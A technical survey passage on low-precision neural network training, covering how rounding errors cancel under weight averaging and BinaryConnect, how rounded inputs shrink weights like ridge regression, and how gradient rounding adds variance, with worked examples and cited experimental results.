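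E‖w̄ − w*‖² ≤ ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(η²μ²T²) + (η²σ² + dΔ²/4)/(η²μ²T).

The first term comes from the starting point and the second from the noise. For the single weight, the second term gives 62/T, while the direct calculation gave 12.5/T, because the proof uses the largest possible variance, Δ²/4, for every rounding. The gap widens as the learning rate falls, because the rounding part of the bound grows as 1/η² and the actual error only as 1/η. Replacing dΔ²/4 with the bound of Li and colleagues on the variance of one rounding step, √d·Δ·η·G, would make the rounding part grow as 1/η too.

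Yang and colleagues tested the theorem on a linear regression with 256 weights and 4,096 data points, using 8-bit fixed point with six fractional bits. Low-precision SGD without averaging leveled off at a higher error than 32-bit SGD. The averaged low-precision weights kept improving at roughly the 1/T rate and ended closer to the optimum than the optimum rounded to the same 8-bit format.

### What changes when the curvature varies

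If the loss is not quadratic, the mean of the gradients differs from the gradient at the mean. Take a single weight whose gradient is w + w²/2, so that the curvature rises by 1 for each unit of w. Repeating the summation, with all the noise averaged away, leaves

w̄ + ½·(mean of w²) = 0.

The mean of w² is 0.0062, the error floor of the last iterate, so the averaged weight settles at about −0.003 instead of 0. Its squared error is about 0.00001, roughly 600 times smaller than that floor. The shift is proportional to the floor and therefore to Δ, so the squared error is proportional to Δ².

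Yang and colleagues prove this scaling for strongly convex losses. Let L₂ bound how fast the curvature changes, meaning that the matrices of second derivatives at two points differ by at most L₂ times the distance between the points. Let G bound how far a batch gradient can be from the true one. With a learning rate of √d·Δ/G, and with averaging that starts only after low-precision SGD has reached its floor, the averaged weights converge to a squared distance of at most

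5808·L₂²G²dΔ²/μ⁴.

The remaining terms of the bound shrink as 1/T or faster. For a quadratic, L₂ is zero and the floor disappears. The constant is far too large for the bound to predict an actual error. With L₂, G, d and μ all equal to 1 and Δ = 1/64, the floor is 1.4, roughly 100,000 times the value in the single-weight example. The exponent of Δ is more useful, because it shows that one more fractional bit quarters this floor but only halves the floor without averaging. Averaging should therefore reach a given accuracy with about half as many fractional bits.

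### The experiments of 2019

Yang and colleagues tested that prediction on the MNIST logistic regression. They used a learning rate of 0.01 and averaged the weights at every step after the first 600,000. The table gives the percentage of training images that each model misclassified.

| Fractional bits | Last iterate | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 7.07 | 6.60 |
| 10 | 7.21 | 6.57 |
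| 8 | 7.82 | 6.61 |
| 6 | 8.31 | 6.78 |
| 4 | 11.64 | 7.21 |
| 2 | 16.27 | 7.98 |

Averaged weights with four fractional bits match the last iterate with ten. The averaged four-bit model had a test-image error of 7.62%, slightly below the 7.84% of plain 32-bit SGD. The error rate does not closely follow the Δ² law. Going from four bits to two multiplies Δ² by 16, but the gap in error to the averaged 32-bit model rose only from 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. The theorem bounds the distance to the best weights, and a classifier's error rate depends on that distance only indirectly.

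The CIFAR image classifiers were trained with weights, activations, backward signals, gradients and momentum all rounded to 8 bits in block floating point. The table shows test errors in percent.

| Network and dataset | 32-bit SGD | 32-bit averaged | 8-bit SGD | 8-bit averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.81 | 6.51 | 7.61 | 6.70 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 4.63 | 4.03 | 5.83 | 5.01 |
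| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 27.23 | 25.93 | 29.59 | 26.65 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 22.20 | 19.95 | 23.97 | 21.76 |

Yang and colleagues compare the last column with the first, and find that 8-bit training with averaging matches or beats 32-bit SGD in three of the four rows. But averaging also helps in 32 bits, so the second column is the fairer baseline for measuring the damage from rounding. For VGG-16, averaging reduced that damage from 0.8 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and from 2.4 to 0.7 on CIFAR-100. For PreResNet-164, the damage barely changed, falling from 1.2 to 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 and staying at 1.8 on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that these runs also rounded activations and gradients. In Wang and Mahoney's regression analysis, averaging reduces the damage from rounding in the forward pass but not in the backward pass.

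The frequency of averaging made little difference to the final error. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, averaging after every batch gave an error of 28.85% after one epoch (one pass over the data), against 30.00% when averaging once per epoch, but the difference was nearly gone after 20 epochs. This fits with the weights staying correlated over many steps, so that neighbouring steps add almost no new information. The average needed slightly more precision than the weights. Storing it in 9 bits left the error essentially unchanged, while 8 bits raised it from 26.65% to 26.85%.

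Averaging helped less on ImageNet. After 90 epochs, a ResNet-18 had an error of 30.49% in 32 bits and 36.56% in 8 bits. Ten more epochs with averaging lowered these errors to 29.74% and 34.89%, which narrowed the gap from about 6 points to about 5. Thirty epochs of averaging lowered the 8-bit error only to 34.34%. These results are from 2019 and cover small classifiers trained without a high-precision copy of the weights. They show that averaging recovers part of the accuracy lost by storing weights in low precision, and that the fraction recovered varies widely between networks.

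Averaging has since also been used just before a finished high-precision model is converted to low precision. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, saved ten sets of weights, 500 steps apart, near the end of training language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. A plain average of the ten cuts the variance of the training noise to a tenth, but its weights are on average 2,250 steps old. An average that favours recent weights reduces that age to 1,500 steps and keeps about 13% of the variance. On a model of 125 million parameters, the plain average did better after rounding to 2 bits, and the one that favours recent weights did better at 4 bits. If a model is still improving, including old weights in the average loses some of its recent progress, which is the same effect as the term (w₀ − w_T)/(ηT)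 in the quadratic.

### A high-precision copy also averages

BinaryConnect, which keeps a high-precision copy of the weights, changes where the rounding error enters the update:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η·g(Q(wₜ)).

On a quadratic with minimum w*, the gradient at the rounded weight is H(wₜ + rₜ − w*) + nₜ, where wₜ is the high-precision copy, rₜ is the rounding error and nₜ is the batch noise. The rounding error changes the copy by −ηHrₜ, so the learning rate scales it just as it scales the batch noise. The copy equals its starting value minus η times a sum of gradients, each measured at a different rounded version of the weights. The effect of each error fades over about 1/(ηh) steps, where h is the curvature. With h = 1 and η = 0.001, the copy averages over roughly the last thousand rounding errors.

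With unbiased rounding, the single weight settles at a mean squared error of about η(σ² + v)/2, where v is the variance of one rounding and is at most Δ²/4. For σ = 1 and Δ = 1/64, rounding adds at most 0.006% to the error of exact SGD, whereas storing the same weight on the same grid raised that error twelvefold. Lowering the learning rate again reduces the error, because the high-precision copy then averages over a longer period.

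The high-precision copy takes extra memory, which has to be fast because the processor reads and writes the copy at every step. SWALP's average can stay in slower memory because the algorithm updates it as rarely as once per epoch.

Li and colleagues give two guarantees for BinaryConnect, both for the average of the high-precision copy. For a convex loss with curvature at most λ on a region of diameter D, and a learning rate falling as 1/√t, the excess loss falls to a floor of

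√d·Δ·λ·D.

This is no improvement on the floor for stored low-precision weights, which is also proportional to √d·Δ. The second guarantee assumes curvature of at least μ and a learning rate of 1/(μ(t+1)). The excess loss is then at most

(1 + log(T+1))·G²/(2μT) + D·L₂·√d·Δ/2,

with L₂ again bounding how fast the curvature changes and G bounding the root-mean-square length of the gradient. For a quadratic loss L₂ is zero, so the copy converges to the true minimum. Li and colleagues state this as a corollary, and it mirrors the result for SWALP.

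The floor in the second guarantee is larger than necessary. The proof bounds the effect of changing curvature in terms of the squared rounding error, which is at most dΔ², and then replaces the square with the error itself, which is at most √d·Δ. This replacement is valid only if √d·Δ is at most 1, and in that case it loosens the bound. Keeping the square gives a floor of D·L₂·d·Δ²/2, which scales with Δ², as SWALP's does.

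*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) surveys later theoretical work that interprets BinaryConnect as a form of mirror descent or dual averaging, which are standard optimization methods. These methods collect gradients in one set of variables and evaluate the loss at a transformed version of them. In BinaryConnect, those variables are the high-precision copy and the transformation is the rounding.

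### Nearest rounding and the weight that never settles

Li and colleagues write that their BinaryConnect results hold for both stochastic and nearest rounding. A small example in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the corollary for nearest rounding. The example has loss (θ − ¼)² and a single weight θ, which is rounded to the nearest integer, with ½ rounding up. Training starts at θ = ½ and uses the exact gradient at the rounded weight, with no batch noise.

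At θ = ½ the rounded weight is 1 and the gradient is 2·(1 − ¼) = 1.5, so the copy moves down by 1.5η. It is now just below ½, so the rounded weight is 0 and the gradient is −0.5. The copy climbs by 0.5η per step and is back at ½ after three steps. The rounded weight repeats 1, 0, 0, 0 forever.

The rounded weights average ¼, the true minimum, but the high-precision copy stays within 1.5η of ½. The average loss of the rounded weights is ¼·(9/16) + ¾·(1/16) = 3/16, while the best integer, 0, has a loss of 1/16. This gap of 1/8 does not shrink with a smaller learning rate or a longer run. If training stops at a random step, the rounded weight is 1 with probability ¼, and the loss is then 9/16.

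The copy does not settle at ¼ as the corollary implies, even with the corollary's learning-rate schedule, because any copy below ½ moves up and any copy above ½ moves down. The corollary fails here because of a step in the proof of the second guarantee. Li and colleagues split the gradient at the rounded weight into the gradient at the copy, a term equal to the curvature times the rounding error, and a remainder from changing curvature. They drop the middle term because they take the rounding error to have mean zero. That is true of stochastic rounding at every value of the copy, but not of nearest rounding, whose error near ½ is always close to +½ or −½, depending only on which side the copy is on. The corollary and the second guarantee therefore require unbiased rounding. The first guarantee still holds with nearest rounding because its proof uses only the size of the rounding error, and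 its floor applies to quadratics too.

Stochastic rounding makes the copy in this example converge to ¼. During training, however, the rounded weight is 1 a quarter of the time, so the average loss is still 3/16. The benefit comes at the end, when rounding the finished copy to the nearest integer gives 0, the best integer.

The mean of the rounded weights was right even under nearest rounding, and this holds for every quadratic. Summing the BinaryConnect update over T steps gives

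H·(mean of Q(wₜ) − w*) = (w₀ − w_T)/(ηT) − n̄,

with no rounding term at all. The copy carries each rounding error over into later steps, which then correct for it. The mean of the rounded weights is itself a high-precision number, though, so it does not help anyone who wants to run the model in low precision.

For convex losses and deterministic rounding, Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap. The bound includes a term that does not shrink with training, the product of the root-mean-square gradient at the rounded weights and the root-mean-square rounding error. In the example this product is about 0.43, about 3.5 times the actual gap of 0.125. They use the example to justify a constant term for forward-pass rounding in their scaling law for language models.

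The same oscillation appears in real networks. Yang and Aamodt (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution*, trained language models of up to 610 million parameters with weights and activations of 2 bits or fewer, and found dense clusters of weights at the boundaries where rounding switches from one grid point to the next. They also show a two-weight problem in which the first weight flips between 0 and 1, and each flip reverses the direction in which the gradient pushes the second, so the second makes little progress. To break up the clusters, they move the weights after every update to the nearest set of values with a bell-shaped distribution around zero. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.5 points on average and increased training time by 4%.

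### Conditions for cancellation

Rounding errors cancel only if their mean is zero. If a rule with stored low-precision weights has an average error b per step, then by the formula for w̄ the averaged weight stays b/(ηh) away from the optimum, however long the run. Because b is divided by the learning rate η, even a tiny bias can matter. A chip that draws eight random bits and truncates the rounding probability has an average bias of about Δ/512, which at η = 0.001 and curvature 1 shifts the average by about two grid steps. With 16 random bits the shift is under 1% of a step. Nearest rounding is the extreme case, and in the Langevin-sampling study of Zhang and colleagues it raised the test error of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 run with stored weights from 5.86% to 7.44%. Clipping also violates the zero-mean condition, and the SWALP theorems assume that no weight leaves the range of the format.

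Each step also needs fresh randomness. If a weight reuses the random number 0.3 at every step, the rounding rule becomes a fixed threshold that erases every upward update smaller than 0.3Δ and every downward update smaller than 0.7Δ. The errors are still unbiased over all the random numbers the weight might have drawn, but not over the steps of this run. Different weights may share a random number within a step, because the SWALP bound for quadratics adds up their variances and does not depend on their errors being independent. Sharing reduces the chip area and energy needed to generate random numbers.

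For rounding errors to cancel in the average, the gradient must be close to linear in the weights over the range in which they fluctuate. Li and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks nearly meet this condition late in training, near a minimum, which is a reason to start averaging only after a warm-up.

Finally, the run must be long enough, because errors in stored weights start to cancel only after about 1/(ηh) steps in a direction of curvature h. With η = 0.001, that is a thousand steps for curvature 1 and a million for curvature 0.001. In a run much shorter than a million steps, the weight drifts along the flatter direction like a random walk, and averaging over the whole run reduces the accumulated squared error only to a third. Flat directions add little to the risk per unit of squared error, but high-dimensional data can have very many of them.

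## Rounded inputs and activations: noise, shrinkage and bias

In linear regression, the weight appears only once in the gradient, so its rounding errors can cancel if the rounding is unbiased. The input appears twice, so even unbiased rounding of the input can produce a gradient that is wrong on average, and longer training then brings the model closer to the wrong weights.

### One rounded copy or two

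Write the rounded input as Q(x) = x + e, where the error e has mean zero for every x and covariance D(x) = E[e eᵀ | x]. If both passes use the same rounded copy, the expected gradient for one example is

E[Q(x)·(Q(x)·w − y)] = x·(x·w − y) + D(x)·w.

The terms with a single e average to zero, but the product of e with itself does not. It leaves the extra term D(x)·w, which pulls every weight toward zero in proportion to its size. For example, if a single input is 0.3, its weight is 2 and the label is 0.6, the prediction equals the label and the exact gradient is zero. On the integer grid, the input rounds to 1 with probability 0.3, which gives a gradient of 1·(2 − 0.6) = 1.4. Otherwise it rounds to 0 and the gradient is zero. The mean gradient is 0.42, which is the rounding variance, 0.21, times the weight.

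Zhang, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The ZipML Framework for Training Models with End-to-End Low Precision*, remove the bias by using two independently rounded copies of each input, one for each pass. The two errors are uncorrelated, so the expected product of the copies is exactly xxᵀ. The second copy takes little extra memory, because both copies are grid points next to the same number and can be stored as the lower grid point plus one bit per copy. They also warn that training on a single copy can diverge. For least squares with a small learning rate it does converge, because the extra term only pulls the weights toward zero, but it reaches different weights.

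Independent copies still add noise. For a single input with rounding variance v and exact prediction error r = xw − y, the gradient with two copies is (x + e₂)(r + e₁w), and rounding adds a variance of

v·x²w² + v·r² + v²·w².

The first term comes from the forward copy and stays large even when the model fits well. The second comes from the backward copy and shrinks with the prediction error, down to the level of the label noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove a bound for many inputs with the same three parts. With d inputs and s evenly spaced levels per number, the added variance is at most of order d/s². Ignoring constants, about log₂√d bits per number are therefore enough to keep the rounding noise no larger than batch noise of variance 1. For a million inputs, that is about ten bits.

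Two independently rounded copies of the input are enough for squared loss because its gradient contains the input twice. A loss whose gradient is a polynomial of higher degree needs more copies and has a noisier gradient estimate. For logistic regression, Zhang, Li and colleagues approximate the gradient by a polynomial, but at 8 bits, using one rounded copy throughout worked about as well. The bias is tiny at that precision. For data scaled to between −1 and 1, 8 bits give a grid spacing of 0.0078 and a rounding variance of at most 0.000015.

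The linear layers of a neural network also use their inputs in both passes. *ActNN* (2021) saves memory by storing activations in about 2 bits for the backward pass, while the forward pass uses the exact values. A linear layer uses the rounded copy only once, so its gradient stays unbiased. Normalization layers, which rescale each feature to a standard mean and spread, multiply the stored activation by itself in the backward pass, so *ActNN* keeps two independently rounded copies for them.

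### The shifted minimum

Averaging the gradient over the data shows where training with one shared copy ends up. Let D now be the average of D(x) over all inputs. Since E[xy] = Hw*, the expected gradient is (H + D)w − Hw*, and it vanishes at

w_q = (H + D)⁻¹Hw*.

The same weights minimize the expected loss on rounded inputs, because

½·E[(y − Q(x)·w)²] = L(w) + ½·wᵀDw.

Rounding the label does not move this minimum, because the label enters the gradient only once. The distance to the original optimum is w* − w_q = (H + D)⁻¹Dw*. Putting it into the formula for the excess risk gives the cost of the shift when the finished model receives exact inputs:

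½·w*ᵀ D(H + D)⁻¹H(H + D)⁻¹D w*.

In one dimension, the learned weight is w* · h/(h + D), where h is the input variance. The table uses D = 0.01 and w* = 1. Losses are relative to the best possible loss on exact inputs.

| Input variance h | Learned weight w_q | Loss of w_q on exact inputs | Loss of w_q on rounded inputs | Loss of w* on rounded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.00005 | 0.00495 | 0.005 |
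| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

With a rounding variance of 0.01, an input of variance 1 loses about 1% of its weight, and one of variance 0.01 loses half. When the model is evaluated on exact inputs, this shrinkage raises the risk most for inputs whose variance equals the rounding variance. Stronger inputs lose little weight. An input of variance 0.0001 loses nearly all of its weight, but ignoring it completely would raise the risk by only 0.00005. High-dimensional data can have many such weak directions, and then the small increases in risk add up.

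The ranking of the two solutions reverses in the last two columns. If the finished model receives rounded inputs, w* adds 0.005 to the risk in every row. That is as bad as ignoring the input for h = 0.01, and a hundred times worse for h = 0.0001. Training with two independent copies leads to w*, which is right for exact inputs, while training with one shared copy leads to w_q, which is right for rounded inputs. Whether the bias counts as an error therefore depends on which kind of input the finished model will receive.

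The bias also takes time to develop. If the weight starts at zero and noise is ignored, its value after a total learning rate of τ = ηT is w* times h/(h + D)·(1 − e^(−(h+D)τ)). For h = D = 0.01 and τ = 10, that is 0.091w*, against 0.095w* in exact training, although the two runs will eventually differ by a factor of two. Shrinkage stays small while τ is well below 1/D, which for this D and a learning rate of 0.001 means well below 100,000 steps.

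### Which directions shrink

With additive error of strength ε, as in an integer format, D = ε·I, and the weight along any direction whose variance is below ε shrinks by more than half. The idealized multiplicative error gives D = ε·H, so w_q = w*/(1 + ε) and the weights shrink by the same factor in every direction. At ε = 0.01, this shrinkage increases the loss on exact inputs by only about a ten-thousandth of the variance that the inputs explain.

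The multiplicative model understates the damage from floating-point rounding when inputs are strongly correlated, because real formats round each coordinate separately. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Their sum and difference (each divided by √2) have variances of 1.99 and 0.01. If rounding adds an independent error of variance 0.01 to each input, D is 0.01·I, and the weight on the difference halves, as it would in an integer format.

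Nearest rounding also shrinks the weights when the grid is fine. If an input is spread smoothly over many grid cells, the error of nearest rounding is almost uncorrelated with the input and has variance Δ²/12, so D is half as large as under stochastic rounding. On a coarse grid with step 1, a Gaussian input with standard deviation 0.1 almost always rounds to zero under nearest rounding, and the model learns nothing from it. Stochastic rounding sends the same input to ±1 about 8% of the time. The rounded input then has a variance of 0.08, compared with 0.01 for the original, so a single shared copy preserves one eighth of the weight, and two independent copies preserve all of it but with much more noise.

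### Ridge regression by accident

Ridge regression adds a penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. With additive error of strength ε, the term ½·wᵀDw equals this penalty with λ = ε. Theorists showed in the 1990s that deliberately adding random noise to the inputs during training has the same effect.

A penalty helps when data are scarce. In the one-dimensional problem with N training examples and label noise of variance σ², the best ridge penalty is σ²/(N·w*²). With σ = w* = 1, a rounding variance of 0.01 is ideal for a hundred examples. For a million examples, the best penalty is 0.000001, ten thousand times smaller than that rounding variance. Unlike the ridge penalty λ, which the user tunes on held-out data, D is determined by the number format and the scale of the inputs.

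A series of papers in numerical analysis studies the same effect through singular values. If N inputs form the rows of a matrix A with d columns, the squared singular values of A are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, so they measure how much the data vary in each direction. If stochastic rounding turns A into Ã, the expected value of ÃᵀÃ is AᵀA plus a diagonal matrix holding the total rounding variance of each column. This is N times the earlier sum H + D.

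*Small singular values can increase in lower precision* (Boutsikas, Drineas and Ipsen, 2023) examines deterministic conversion to a shorter format. Converting a matrix from 64 to 32 bits can raise its smallest singular value from about 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻⁸, while the large singular values barely change. The paper proves lower bounds on the small singular values after conversion, for the case where they were originally smaller than the rounding error and the others were more than four times larger than it. The increase comes mainly from the part of the error outside the space spanned by the matrix's columns, where it cannot cancel any part of the matrix. In a tall matrix, almost all of the error lies there.

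For unbiased random rounding, Dexter, Boutsikas and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Rounding Implicitly Regularizes Tall-and-Thin Matrices*, prove a bound that does not depend on how small the singular value was before. If R is the largest rounding error of any entry, the smallest singular value after rounding is with high probability at least about

R·√(N·ν),

where ν, between 0 and 1, is the average rounding variance in the least affected column, divided by R². The bound holds even if some columns of A are copies of others. It gives nothing if the entries already lie on the grid, because then ν is zero. In tests on matrices with 10,000 rows and 10, 100 or 1,000 columns, the smallest singular value was never more than 6% below the estimate. The theorem itself is far weaker than these tests suggest. One correction term alone needs N above 10⁵⁰ before it falls to a half.

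*Stochastic Rounding Increases Small Singular Values* (Ma, Yu and Drineas, 2026) closes much of that gap. For a million rows, the earlier theorem allowed at most about 16 columns, whereas the new one allows the number of columns to be a fixed fraction of the number of rows. It still does not cover nearly square matrices. The paper also shows that rounding increases the small singular values as a group, not only the smallest. If a large gap separates the top k singular values from the rest, the sum of the squares of the rest grows in expectation by at least roughly the sum of the d − k smallest column variances. This result requires strong assumptions, including that the top k singular values are of similar size and that the rounding error is small relative to them.

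Rounding noise can speed up training by improving the conditioning of the data. If the data variances range from 1 to 0.0001, the condition number is 10,000, and adding a rounding variance of 0.01 in every direction reduces it to 100. SGD then needs about a hundredth of the steps to converge in the weakest direction, but it converges to w_q. The variance that rounding adds in that direction carries no information about the label.

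An example from Dexter and colleagues shows the trade-off. Every entry of a matrix with two columns is ½, and the grid contains only 0 and 1. Nearest rounding leaves the two columns identical. Stochastic rounding makes them differ, with a probability of failure that falls exponentially with the number of rows. Suppose every label is 1. On the exact data, any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. After stochastic rounding, the single best solution has both weights equal to ⅔, and it predicts ⅔ on the exact inputs, with a loss of 0.056. After nearest rounding, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the rounded data perfectly, but they predict ½ on the exact inputs, with a loss of 0.125. Stochastic rounding is therefore better if the model is later used on exact inputs, and nearest rounding is better if it is used on rounded ones.

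### Activations and curved losses

In a neural network the rounded number usually passes through further nonlinear steps before it reaches the loss. Let ℓ(a) be the loss as a function of one activation a, and let unbiased rounding add an error e of variance v. Expanding to second order gives

E[ℓ(a + e)] ≈ ℓ(a) + ½·ℓ″(a)·v.

The first-order term disappears because the error has mean zero, and the expected loss rises by half the curvature times the error variance. For example, suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a score of 2.5, or a probability of 92.4%, for a loss of 0.0789. Rounding the score to 2 or 3 with equal probability raises the expected loss to 0.0878, and the formula gives 0.0877.

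The average gradient changes too, because the gradient of the loss is a nonlinear function of the score. The exact gradient with respect to the score is −0.0759, and the average over the two rounded scores is −0.0833, so unbiased rounding of the activation makes the average gradient about 10% too large in magnitude. With squared loss this bias would be zero, because the gradient is linear in the score.

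Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extend the expansion to noise in every layer. If layer k receives independent noise of variance v_k, the expected loss grows by

½·Σₖ vₖ·tr(JₖᵀCJₖ)

plus higher-order terms. Jₖ holds the sensitivities of the network's outputs to the activations of layer k, and C is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For linear regression with noisy inputs, Jₖ is the weight vector and C is 1, which gives the ridge penalty again. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, C depends only on the predicted probabilities and is close to zero when the model is confident, so noise costs most on uncertain predictions. In their experiments, networks trained with this penalty and networks trained with actual noise followed nearly the same test-loss curves. They also found that the noise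 produced better-calibrated classifiers, whose stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely. Their noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance, whereas the variance of rounding depends on where a number falls between grid points, so the formula carries over to rounding only as an approximation for small errors.

Chmiel, Banner and colleagues (2021), in *Logarithmic Unbiased Quantization*, conclude that stochastic rounding should not be used in the forward pass. Because of the nonlinearity, it cannot make the network's output unbiased, and it has a larger mean squared error than nearest rounding. In their test with 4-bit rounding of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, nearest rounding did better in the forward pass and stochastic rounding did better in the backward pass. The expansion supports a milder version of the argument, since stochastic rounding does remove the first-order error. Nearest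 rounding leaves that error in place, but much of it cancels because a layer sums thousands of such errors with different signs, and the second-order term is on average half as large as with stochastic rounding.

### Training for a rounded model

Rounding can add a term to the expected loss that the training gradient omits. Suppose a regression rounds its prediction x·w, with a mean-zero error of variance ε(x·w)². The expected loss gains a term ½ε·E[(x·w)²], so the best weights for a model that runs with this rounding are w*/(1 + ε), where w* is the best weight vector without rounding. But the usual gradient uses the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding operation when differentiating. The rounded prediction enters this gradient linearly, so the error averages out and training moves toward w*.

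The same happens with rounded weights. On a quadratic loss, BinaryConnect with stochastic rounding brings the high-precision copy to w*, so the rounding during training does nothing to prepare the model for being rounded afterwards. Kwun, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *LOTION*, instead train in high precision on the expected loss under rounding, which for a quadratic loss is

L(w) + ½·Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ·Δ²·fᵢ(1 − fᵢ),

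where fᵢ is the position of weight i between its two grid neighbours, from 0 to 1. The penalty pushes weights toward grid points, and it weighs most on weights with high curvature.

They compared the methods on a linear regression with 12,000 inputs and 4-bit weights in the finished model. Each figure is the better of two results, from rounding the final weights to the nearest grid point or at random. Training on the expected loss gave a validation loss of 0.140, and rounding the true optimum w* gave 0.206. Training with random rounding in the forward pass gave 0.332, and with nearest rounding 0.792. So even in a linear problem, rounding the best weights for exact arithmetic did not give the best 4-bit model.

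### Tests on two neural networks

Wang and Mahoney tested shared and independent rounding on two networks. One is a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, which they trained for 25 epochs with 16 random seeds. The table gives its mean test loss, for which two standard errors range from 0.003 to 0.006. Bits are mantissa bits, and "rounded" means the forward activations are also rounded at test time.

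| Activation rounding in training | Loss, run exactly | Loss, run rounded | Accuracy, run exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.620 | – | 56.4% |
| Forward only, 1 bit | 1.624 | 1.672 | 56.5% |
| Forward only, 2 bits | 1.621 | 1.634 | 56.5% |
| Forward only, 3 bits | 1.621 | 1.624 | 56.4% |
| Independent copies, 1 bit | 1.621 | 1.671 | 56.5% |
| Independent copies, 2 bits | 1.622 | 1.636 | 56.4% |
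| Shared copy, 1 bit | 1.558 | 1.603 | 56.9% |
| Shared copy, 2 bits | 1.608 | 1.621 | 56.4% |

The shared copy beat independent copies at both precisions, and at one bit it beat training without rounding by 0.06. Linear theory with unlimited fresh data predicts an advantage for the shared copy only when the model is run with rounded activations, but here it also did better with exact activations. The likely reason is regularization, since this network saw the same 50,000 images 25 times and had room to overfit. Accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, so most of the gain in loss must have come from better-calibrated confidence, as in the noise experiments of Camuto and colleagues. Wang and Mahoney did not test this explanation directly.

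The other network is a six-layer transformer with 30 million parameters, trained on about 200 million tokens of web text, each seen once. Rounding the activations increased its validation loss in every case. The loss was 4.185 without added rounding. With one bit it was 4.245 for independent copies and 4.224 for a shared copy, and with two bits it was 4.202 and 4.198. The shared copy was clearly better at one bit, but at two bits the difference of 0.004 was smaller than its uncertainty. The increase in loss fits the ridge picture, because a model that sees each token once has little to gain from a penalty against overfitting. However, the ridge picture does not explain why sharing still beat independent rounding at one bit.

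They also rounded other numbers in the transformer one at a time. Rounding the backward signals to 2 bits left the loss unchanged at 4.185. Rounding the weights to 2 bits in the forward pass and storing all parameters in 7 bits each gave 4.191, a change close to the noise between runs. Combining all three with independent 2-bit activations raised the loss by 0.034 to 4.219, and the activations alone accounted for 0.017 of that increase. Storing the parameters with 3 mantissa bits was far worse, at 4.356.

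In the image classifier, nearly all the harm from forward rounding occurred at test time. Running the trained model with rounding instead of exact arithmetic raised the loss by 0.048 with one mantissa bit, 0.013 with two and 0.003 with three. The increase shrank about fourfold with each added bit, as the second-order expansion predicts for an error variance proportional to 4^(-p).

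## Rounded gradients: added variance, batch size and training length

Unbiased rounding of the prediction error, the signal passed backward, adds noise to the gradient but leaves its expected value unchanged, because the error enters the gradient only once. An input enters twice, so even unbiased rounding of it can shift the minimum. Batch sampling already makes gradients noisy, and more steps, more data or a lower learning rate can compensate for that noise. Rounding gradients therefore does little harm as long as it adds little noise compared with batch sampling.

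Developers round gradients to reduce traffic between machines or to make the multiplications in the backward pass take less compute. When several machines train one model together, each computes a gradient on its own examples, rounds the finished gradient once per step, and sends it to the others in the shorter format. In a low-precision backward pass, every layer rounds the signal it receives, so an error made near the output travels through all the layers below.

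### Sending gradients between machines

Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016), in *QSGD*, studied rounding for communication. Their method divides each of the d gradient entries by the length ‖v‖ of the whole gradient and rounds its size stochastically to one of the levels 0, 1/s, 2/s and so on up to 1. The receiver multiplies by ‖v‖ again, so the grid spacing is Δ = ‖v‖/s. They prove that the rounding is unbiased and that

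E‖Q(v) − v‖² ≤ min(d/s², √d/s)·‖v‖².

Both parts follow from the variance of stochastic rounding. Each entry has variance at most Δ²/4, so the sum over d entries is at most a quarter of the first part. The variance of an entry vᵢ is also at most Δ·|vᵢ|, and summing this bound gives the second part, which is smaller when s is below √d. The same sum produced the factor √d in the error floor for stored low-precision weights. But with rounded gradients, the learning rate multiplies the rounding error along with the rest of the gradient, so a lower learning rate reduces the error's effect.

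Large integers are rare among the rounded entries, so a code that gives small integers short codewords compresses them further. With s = √d, rounding at most doubles the expected squared length of the gradient, and a message takes at most 2.8d + 32 bits instead of 32d. When noise limits the speed of training, the number of steps grows in proportion to that squared length. Even if training takes twice as many steps, sending 2.8 bits per entry reduces total traffic by a factor of about 5.7.

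At the coarsest setting, s = 1, a gradient with a million entries takes only about 20,000 bits, but the bound on its squared length grows 1,001-fold. If training needed 1,001 times as many steps, it would send about 20 million bits for every step of exact training, compared with 5.6 million with a thousand levels and 32 million without rounding. The squared length grows less than this worst case for gradients dominated by a few large entries, because the sum of the absolute values of their entries is well below √d·‖v‖.

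When machines round their gradients independently, averaging those gradients also divides the rounding variance by the number of machines. Alistarh and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 image classifier to full accuracy on 16 GPUs 1.8 times as fast with rounded gradients as with 32-bit gradients.

### Variance from every layer of the backward pass

In *A Statistical Framework for Low-bitwidth Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2020) analysed a deep network whose forward pass rounds weights and activations deterministically. The backward pass uses the straight-through estimator and rounds the signal at each layer without bias. Their first theorem states that the resulting gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient that the same rounded model would have with an exact backward pass. This holds because each layer multiplies the rounded signal by matrices that the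 forward pass has already fixed, so rounding does not change the signal's expected value at any layer. Any error from rounding in the forward pass remains.

Their second theorem splits the variance. Let Gₗ be the signal that arrives at layer l, and γ(k,l) the matrix that carries it down to the weights of a lower layer k. Then

Var[rounded gradient] = Var[batch gradient] + Σₗ Σₖ≤ₗ E[Var(Q(Gₗ)·γ(k,l) | Gₗ)].

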